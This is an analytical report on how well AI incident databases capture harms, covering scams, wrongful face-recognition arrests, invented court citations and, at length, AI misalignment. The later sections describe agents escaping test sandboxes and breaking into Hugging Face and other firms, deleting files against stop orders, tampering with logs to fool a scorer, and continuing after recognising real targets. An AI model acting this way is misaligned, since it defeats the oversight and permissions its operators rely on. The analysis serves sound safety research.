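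Mengesha and colleagues found 21 AIID entries for 2025 that matched deepfake investment scams aimed at US residents. That is about one entry for every 200 investment complaints that mention AI. The counts do not measure quite the same thing, because an entry usually describes a scam, which may have many victims, while a complaint usually comes from one victim. A language model's estimate of the number of victims behind the 21 entries ranged from 23 to 970,166, which is too wide to be useful.

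The FBI's label means only that the complaint mentions AI. The bureau warns that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the label could also include cases in which nobody used AI, such as a fake "AI trading" investment. The number is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for AI fraud.

Most victims also never complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud, or roughly one in 20, had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of consumer organisation. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), published by beSpacific, reports that the Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025. This is about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate for online crime in general is also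 about seven times the FBI's, so it appears to have scaled up the FBI's number for AI-enabled fraud and not measured it separately.

KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that 2025 was the first year with figures on these scams, so there is no trend yet. Complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose by about half from 2024. AIID's matching entries rose similarly, from 13 to 21, but with so few entries the similarity may be chance.

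The complaints support AIID's picture of fraud as a large and costly form of misuse, but they can't show that misuse is more common than error or bias, because people who lose a job offer because of a faulty algorithm don't report it as an internet crime.

### Bias: wrongful arrests after face recognition

For bias, the closest thing to an independent record is a tally of people whom US police wrongly arrested after a false face match. The American Civil Liberties Union, a legal advocacy group, compiles it from documented cases. Mengesha and colleagues report ten cases across eight states by the end of 2024, including two in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the title of its 2026 page, the group puts the number at "more than a dozen".

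AIID has more cases than the tally. The researchers' search found six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024. The 2024 entries described between 15 and 71 arrests. One likely reason for the difference is that AIID includes allegations, whereas the tally covers only documented cases. The language model may also have matched entries that didn't fit.

The tally isn't really independent of the databases, because both depend on cases that reached a court or the press. An arrested person has to learn that police used face recognition before they can complain about it, and some never will. The scale of police use suggests how much could be missing. Seven federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 searches up to April 2023. State and local forces do most face-recognition policing, but nobody systematically counts their searches. In a 2020 sample, 54 of 268 US cities used the technology, and the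 researchers extrapolate to about 27% of jurisdictions in 2024 and 32% in 2025.

They conclude that the trend in harm per use can't be classified. Use is growing, but the harm could be anywhere from a few arrests a year to an unknown fraction of the searches.

Even a complete list of wrongful arrests from facial recognition would not be enough to measure bias. That requires the rate of false matches for each group, which depends on the number of searches as well as the number of mistakes. Auditors can measure these rates by running the same software on photographs of different groups, but they can't count the people harmed this way, because that number depends on how officers use the results. There is no comparable tally for biased lending or hiring.

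### Hallucination: invented citations in court

Charlotin's list of court decisions on hallucinated material has grown quickly. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that it contained about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, some 90% of them from that year. The list had 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, the latter figure reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

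AIID includes only a small share of these cases. Its editors added 29 incidents about formal records from February to July 2026, and not all of them are court cases. Charlotin's list has 897 court decisions for the first half of the year, at least 30 times as many. AIM can combine many cases into one entry. The OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) groups a law firm newsletter's guide to hallucinations with a news story about people who use ChatGPT in small claims.

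Recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Robert reports that Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline. That may be right, but delays in adding cases to the list could explain part of it. If the quarterly figures, which total 1,390, cover the whole list and follow the dates of the decisions, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. Only about 712 of those were on the list at the end of 2025, so the total for earlier years later grew by about a third. The latest quarters have had the least time for such late additions.

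The list includes cases in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. If the other side spots a false citation and the lawyer withdraws it before the judge writes anything, the case will probably not appear. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A looser rule gives a different count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in the United Kingdom by including suspected as well as confirmed ones.

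Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, not lawyers. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", which seems fair given how many documents courts receive. But court cases provide little evidence about hallucinations in medicine, schoolwork or private advice, where no opponent checks the output and nobody keeps an equivalent list.

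### How many cases stand behind one database entry?

The comparisons give very different ratios.

| Harm and period | Database entries | Count from the other record | Cases per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired chatbot responses on self-harm, US, 2025 | 12 in AIID | about 4 million conversations | about 330,000 |
| AI investment scams, US, 2025 | 21 in AIID | 4,356 complaints | about 200 |
| Invented court citations, first half of 2026 | at most 29 in AIID | 897 decisions | at least 30 |
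| Automated vehicle crashes, 2025 | about 300 in AIM | 1,021 US reports | about 3 |
| Wrongful arrests after face matches, US, 2022 and 2024 | 12 in AIID | 4 documented cases | about 0.3 |

The units differ, and so does the severity, since a wrongful arrest always does lasting damage and a chatbot's poor answer may not. Even so, no single multiplier could turn database counts into estimates of true harm. Wrongful arrests have the lowest ratio because the record used for comparison lists so few cases, not because AIID has found nearly all such arrests.

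The ranking of harms in AIID also depends on which outside lists its editors happen to have worked through. Under their guide, an invented citation qualifies once it appears in a filed brief, so most of Charlotin's cases should qualify. If the editors had entered each of the 1,455 cases from May 2026 as a separate incident, misinformation would have had at least 1,455 incidents in June instead of 196, and misuse would have come second with 567. If they had then added every AI-related complaint from the FBI, misuse would have led again by a wide margin. Both rankings would mainly reflect which harms an organisation counts, not which harm is more common in the world.

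### News records and software-security records

Lambros and Wilson's August 2026 study covers 6,639 labelled incidents, of which 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC's news-based collection. The security records describe problems such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The news records describe discrimination, deepfakes and other harm to people. Someone who read only the security records would think AI harm was mostly a matter of insecure software, which the news records rarely cover.

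The sets differ partly because they count different things. A vulnerability report describes a flaw that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. Under AIID's rules, many such reports would count as issues, not incidents. Having 18 times as many records therefore does not by itself make the larger set better evidence of harm.

The mixture affects the study's results. The study compares the incidents with security practitioners' ranking of risks, and the two agree only weakly. Misinformation ranked 13th among practitioners but second by incidents after corrections for labelling errors. Lambros and Wilson attribute this to the many deepfakes and false stories in the AIAAIC records. Prompt injection ranked first among practitioners but only 12th by incidents, perhaps because defences stop most attempts and only successful attacks leave a public record. Three other risks, including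 the deliberate corruption of training data, appeared almost entirely in one set, so the other set could not serve as a check.

The study found 863 incidents of "weaponized" AI abuse and attributes the high count to a broad definition that includes disinformation and deepfakes. That explanation does not fit the data, because there are only 342 news records. At least 521 of the 863 incidents must therefore come from the vulnerability databases, where deepfakes should be rare. Mislabeling is a likely cause of the high count. The high rank of misinformation is also uncertain, because the precision checks left out the news records.

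The two kinds of source are still useful together, because AIID includes few of the flaws a security team needs to fix, and a legislator would learn almost nothing about wrongful arrests from vulnerability reports. But merging them into one total obscures what each source shows, because the mix of harms in that total mostly reflects how many records came from each.

### Harms that no record can measure

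Mengesha and colleagues allow for concluding that the evidence supports no classification. They reach that conclusion in three of their worked cases, one on wrongful arrest after face recognition and two on forms of misuse.

The first is AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. AIID had one matching entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year, while AIM had three, then four. The researchers also used annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon, which draws on investigations by police, insurers and security firms. Confirmed data breaches in finance and insurance rose from 927 to 1,300, but those at companies known to be large fell from 117 to 50. The fall probably reflects which organisations contributed data that year, and most of the breached companies were of unknown size. No source separates breaches that involved AI from those that did not. The researchers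 assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks now use AI in some way, which would make the distinction harder to draw and less useful.

Exposure is harder to measure. Calculating the harm per attack requires the total number of attacks, including failed and undetected ones, which are rarely reported.

Because of the same problem, the researchers don't trust the data enough to classify the trend in deepfake investment scams. Losses and complaints are probably rising, and so, probably, is the number of attempts. The researchers think it more likely than not that attempts are rising faster, which would mean that people are getting better at recognising the scams. Nearly all American adults use the internet and could receive such a scam, but their number hardly changes from year to year and doesn't show how many people criminals targeted. The researchers say voice-clone fraud can be classified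 only with a similarly weak denominator.

Accidental harms are easier to measure in principle because the use of a system can be recorded, for example as miles driven or users logged in. But those figures help only if they are published. There is no public count of how many job or loan applications software has rejected, or of how often people act on a chatbot's medical advice, so researchers can't estimate the total harm or the harm per use in these cases.

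Mengesha and colleagues recommend studying widespread or private harms through surveys and data from the companies that run the systems, rather than through more incident reports. They give non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an example of a harm common enough for a population survey to detect. They also suggest that government authorities may already have enough data to classify the trend in cyberattacks, since financial companies report breaches to them directly.

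## What do the databases say about AI systems acting against human intentions?

The databases contain very few cases of AI systems acting against human intentions, and most of the clear ones date from 2026. Researchers usually call such behaviour misalignment. In the MIT labels on the AI Incident Database (AIID) site, it falls under subdomain 7.1, which AIID defines as AI systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals, especially those of designers or users. At most eight of the 988 labelled incidents can belong to 7.1, because all the other system failures are labelled as lack of capability or robustness (7.3).

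*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar count. The study used GPT-4o to classify the 869 incidents that AIID held in January 2025, and fewer than 1% (at most eight) fell under 7.1. Both counts rest on the same news stories, so their agreement supports the labels but not any estimate of how often such events happen.

Both counts are also too old to include the main cases. The AI Incident Database showed 252 incidents under 7.3 in May 2025 and 253 in July 2026, so hardly any incidents added between those dates have labels.

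### The newer incidents

By late November 2026, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page listed nine incidents in which AI agents appear to have taken actions nobody had authorised. All nine had received their incident numbers since July.

| Incident | What the AI reportedly did | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1604 | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Evaluation |
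| 1627 | Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company and carried on after recognising that it was probably real | Evaluation |
| 1628 | Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Evaluation |
| 1629 | An Anthropic research model broke into a real company's application and stopped on recognising that it was real | Evaluation |
| 1633 | Anthropic and OpenAI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet | Evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute |
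| 1649 | A Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service | Evaluation |
| 1707 | An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Research task |
| 1797 | OpenAI agents flooded a software registry with malicious packages | Unclear |
| 1803 | An OpenAI agent compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers | Evaluation |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* page links to a tenth, from September, in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts in 53 instances.

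The old labels include at most eight such incidents, fewer than these ten. The ten make up about 4% of the roughly 240 incident numbers from 1604 to 1846, but only about 0.5% of the whole database, so a chart covering every year would still show almost nothing under 7.1 even if someone gave all ten that label.

Several other incidents are ordinary errors if the agent misunderstood its task, but fit 7.1 better if it understood and went ahead anyway. An agent built with the software OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, despite her commands to stop (Incident 1542). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory (Incident 1671), and Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 live project files (Incident 1719). The PocketOS deletion is ambiguous for the same reason.

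News reports seldom settle that question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public incident data usually leave out an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. Incidents 1627 and 1629 look much the same from outside because both involved an Anthropic model breaking into a real company during a test. Only the models' reasoning shows that one continued after recognising the target as probably real and the other stopped.

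People can disagree about how to classify an incident even when the model's reasoning is available. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* relays Anthropic's explanation that Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise because the instructions told it that it had no internet access. Although that sounds like a misunderstanding, the institute classes the behaviour as unauthorised resource acquisition because the model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

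### Catalogues of agent failures

Collections that focus on such behaviour contain far more of it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* where agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scores the cases for overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception, and 25 of the 44 involved both.

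METR found 18 of the 44 in its own evaluations, 21 in documents that Anthropic publishes about its models, and three in an OpenAI blog post. The other two came from anonymous disclosures by two companies, so none of the 44 depended on a journalist. METR identified more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests but included in the list only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic's large share is probably due in good part to how much it publishes, so the list doesn't show which company's models misbehave most.

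*The Agent Incident Registry* is broader, with 487 records of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Its curators gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of sources, merged 115 duplicates, and separated events that harmed somebody from demonstrations that harm was possible. They classed 92 records as safety failures, meaning no attacker triggered them, and 87 of those caused real harm.

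The 92 cases include vehicles and robots that simply failed, so they are not a count of misalignment. Of these, 38 involve generative systems in which the agent itself acted, and 34 of those caused harm. One of the registry's examples is a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions. The registry also has no rule for separating misunderstanding from disobedience, so the 38 are best read as possible cases of misalignment.

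The curators warn against using any of these counts as failure rates. One independent research site supplies the largest share of the records, and companies seldom report when a safeguard worked. The curators also work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. Their comparison with a widely used safety test is still useful, because all 1,054 cases in that test involve an attacker who plants instructions for the agent. An agent could pass every case and still delete a database unprompted.

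The largest counts come from user reports. Common Dreams, a news site, describes a study that found nearly 700 cases of AI "scheming" between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, Claude Code told Google's Gemini that a user had a hearing impairment to get it to transcribe a video. Claude Code deceived Gemini to carry out the user's request, so this hardly counts as acting against the user. The larger totals are therefore based on a broader definition of misconduct than METR's.

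### The argument from ordinary harms

The small number of misalignment cases in AIID appears to support giving most money and attention to ordinary harms such as scams, wrongful arrests and invented citations. The argument is that these harms have victims now, while misalignment has produced few documented victims. Researchers can also count the ordinary harms, try a remedy and see whether the count falls.

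Rao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for part of this argument. They compared AIID's incidents with the risks predicted by developers and researchers. They took developers' predictions from model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face, and researchers' predictions from the 967 risks then in the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, with manual checks.

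| MIT domain | Developers' stated risks | Researchers' stated risks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and system failures together | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The researchers' 40% is what their other five figures leave over.)

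Misuse and misinformation make up a larger share of the incidents than of either group's predictions. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot. They urge researchers to work more on malicious use, misinformation and discrimination because incident data show how frequent and severe these harms are.

But Rao and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion where researchers' predictions exceed the incidents. Socioeconomic harms make up 18% of the predictions and 4% of the incidents, which they take as a sign of foresight, since such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. That may well be right, but then a gap between predictions and records can't by itself show who is mistaken. One first needs to estimate how likely each harm is to be recorded. With such an estimate, one could defend researchers' interest in misalignment on the same grounds.

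The percentages also measure concern only loosely. The developers' column counts 37,401 mentions of risk, but 96% of the risk sections in model cards were exact duplicates of others, and a popular model's warning counts again each time somebody copies it. The researchers' column measures how often a risk appears in published lists, not how likely or how bad researchers think it is.

A second version of the argument is that ordinary precautions would deal with misaligned agents too. The security company Recorded Future makes this case in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. It finds that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attacks, such as stealing credentials, although their ability to choose and combine the steps on their own was new. METR's catalogue gives the argument some support. No agent in its 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or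 erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

That reassurance may not last. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to get the test's scorer to accept their cheating.

### Past systems and closed laboratories

The main reply to the argument is that the records describe older and weaker systems. Globaïa's *The Risks*, an educational site's survey of the subject, makes the general point: "Documented harm tracks deployment, not capability." Most of the 988 labelled incidents involve cars, face recognition, scams and chatbots, and few of the systems involved could pursue a goal of their own over many steps. Misaligned agents are missing from the records of those years largely because there were hardly any agents.

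Misalignment is also most likely to appear first in settings that the news does not cover. Developers test their strongest models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that only 2% of AIID's incidents happened before deployment. The MIT scheme counts a system as deployed once end users have it, so an escape during internal testing would count toward that 2%. Seven of the ten newer incidents happened during evaluations. AIID recorded them mainly because companies or a government institute chose to disclose them, or because outsiders noticed them. METR therefore warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

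The last reply, about severity, is that a record of frequent harms can miss most of the danger if one rare event would outweigh them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary AI incidents do 1,000 units of harm a year, and that a catastrophe worth 1,000,000 units has a 1% chance of happening each year. The catastrophe's expected harm is 10,000 units a year, ten times the ordinary total. Yet there is about a 90% chance that it won't happen in the next ten years, and then even a perfect database would have no record of it.

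This works only if the 1% is about right. At 0.01% a year, the expected harm is 100 units, a tenth of the ordinary total, and there is a 99.9% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. Ten such years therefore do very little to show which probability is correct. Both people who want to prioritise catastrophic risk and people who dismiss it have to argue for their probability from something other than incident counts, such as experiments or the behaviour of new models.

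### When silence is evidence

How much an empty category shows depends on the inclusion probability. Suppose that events of some type occur at an average of λ per period, and that each independently becomes a record with probability p. The number of records then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λp, and the chance of finding none is:

P(no record) = e^(−λp)

Compare a world with 20 such events in an average period and a world with one.

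| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no record if λ = 20 | 82% | 0.005% |
| Chance of no record if λ = 1 | 99% | 61% |
| Ratio of the second chance to the first | 1.2 | about 13,400 |

At p = 0.01, the database would usually be empty in both worlds. Someone who initially considered the two worlds equally likely should still give the world of 20 events a 45% chance after seeing no records. At p = 0.5, the same person should almost rule it out. The ratio in the last row equals e^(19p), which reaches 10 when p is about 0.12. So for this comparison, an empty database becomes fairly strong evidence against the world of 20 events once roughly one event in eight gets recorded.

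A lack of records also limits how large λ, the expected number of events, could be. If p is the probability that an event is recorded, zero records let us reject, at the usual 95% level, any λ above about 3/p, which is 300 events at p = 0.01 and six at p = 0.5. AIID's labels allow up to eight cases under 7.1, and eight records would raise the limit to about 14.4/p, which is 1,440 events at p = 0.01 and 29 at p = 0.5. The old labels are therefore consistent with misalignment having been either very rare or fairly common, depending on p, which nobody has measured.

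The formula assumes that each event is recorded independently of the others, which is doubtful for laboratories. Suppose all 20 events happen at one company that has a 50% chance of publishing everything and a 50% chance of publishing nothing. The probability of an empty database is then 50%, whereas the formula gives 0.005%. Anthropic's three incidents, for example, are all dated 30 July 2026 and have 16 reports each, so a single disclosure probably brought them all into AIID. When a few companies hold nearly all the information, an absence of records is much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

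The value of p also rises with severity. If a misaligned system had killed hundreds of people in public, the databases would almost certainly include the event, though perhaps with the wrong cause. The absence of such a record is therefore good evidence that no such disaster has happened, but missing records are poor evidence about agents that cheat, deceive or exceed their permissions inside a company. The estimate of λ for past systems also may not hold for new ones.

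### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in environments meant to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped, and some broke into Hugging Face and obtained solutions to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' conduct. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board.

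For a few days, the public could easily have mistaken the event for misuse. According to the AI Incident Database, the intrusion happened around 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), AIM's first entry on the event, is dated 20 July and describes an attack by an autonomous agent without naming anyone behind it. If OpenAI had not recognised its own agents, or had not said so, a coder could reasonably have classified the break-in under cyberattacks (4.2) and attributed it to an unknown criminal.

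The outside victim in Incident 1604 also mattered because Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate and tell its customers. Incident 1803, in which an OpenAI agent compromised OpenAI's own server, had one report in late November, compared with 12 for Incident 1604.

AIID records the break-in as a single incident. The record lists OpenAI as developer and deployer, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. It displays no taxonomy labels, so the best-known misalignment case is not counted under subdomain 7.1. That subdomain seems the best fit, but dangerous capabilities (7.2), multi-agent risks (7.6) and attacks on AI systems (2.2) are also defensible, and the MIT scheme allows only one subdomain per AIID record.

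AIM has at least ten entries about the same event, dated from 20 July to 6 September. The main one, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classes the event as an AI incident with economic or property harm and reputational harm. The machine-written reason is that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. The OECD's list of harm types would normally place such disruption under public interest, but the entry lacks that label.

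Later entries reshape the event as the news moved on:

- The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines it with cases at Meta and Anthropic, which have their own numbers in AIID, and adds harm to human or fundamental rights.
- The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) presents it as a problem with a new product feature.
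- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges it with the agents' use of a programming website, where they posted more than 18,000 messages.

AIM has ten entries for one event, but it also combines many cases into one entry. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry for more than 300 cases in July, nearly double June's figure, as counted by a project called the Loss of Control Observatory. AIM also has no harm type for an AI that acts against its operators' wishes, so a user would have to search for words such as "rogue" or "escape" to find these entries.

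The break-in appears to have done modest damage. Recorded Future relays a statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. The break-in may have caused less harm than many investment scams in AIID. Cotra still regards it as a serious warning. Globaïa quotes her as saying that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and that a later group of agents might hide its activity better.

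Recorded Future and Cotra are partly answering different questions, one about how the attack succeeded and the other about what the agents were willing to do. The investigation provides evidence on the second question that no news database could have supplied. According to Globaïa's summary, between three and six agents in roughly 1,300 transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did. The summary also attributes the behaviour to a faulty test, in which 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit in the required way. Better test design might have prevented the attack, but the faulty test does not explain why agents that recognised they were exceeding their instructions almost always carried on.

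### What developers must report

Reporting laws could in principle make the databases less dependent on voluntary disclosure. Sidhu and colleagues set out what three of them cover.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
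| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | – |

California's duty is already in force, and New York's begins in 2027. The European duty concerns high-risk systems, and the Act's duties for those systems don't start to apply until December 2027.

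Most misalignment cases on record would fall outside these definitions. The European law requires actual harm, so an agent that escapes but does no serious damage is not reportable. California's law goes further by covering a frontier model (one of the most capable) that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

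It is unclear whether that wording covers the Hugging Face case. Nobody died, so only the clauses on deception and catastrophic risk could apply. The agents tried to tamper with logs, which looks like subverting monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the agents meant to fool the test's scorer, or that the whole episode took place in an evaluation. However, the evaluation measured hacking skill and was not designed to produce deception. After a less dramatic escape, a company might reasonably decide that it had nothing to report.

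A report to an authority would not necessarily reach AIID or AIM either. None of the three laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports, though California's provides for an annual anonymised, aggregated summary. Regulators may therefore learn of misalignment cases that are missing from the public record, and an empty category in a news-based database would be no stronger evidence than before that such cases don't occur.

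The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to have the most serious ones investigated further, including why the agents acted as they did. These logs would include escapes that hurt nobody. If companies also published how many agent runs they had monitored, researchers could calculate the rate of misconduct per run, which neither the news nor the three laws can provide.
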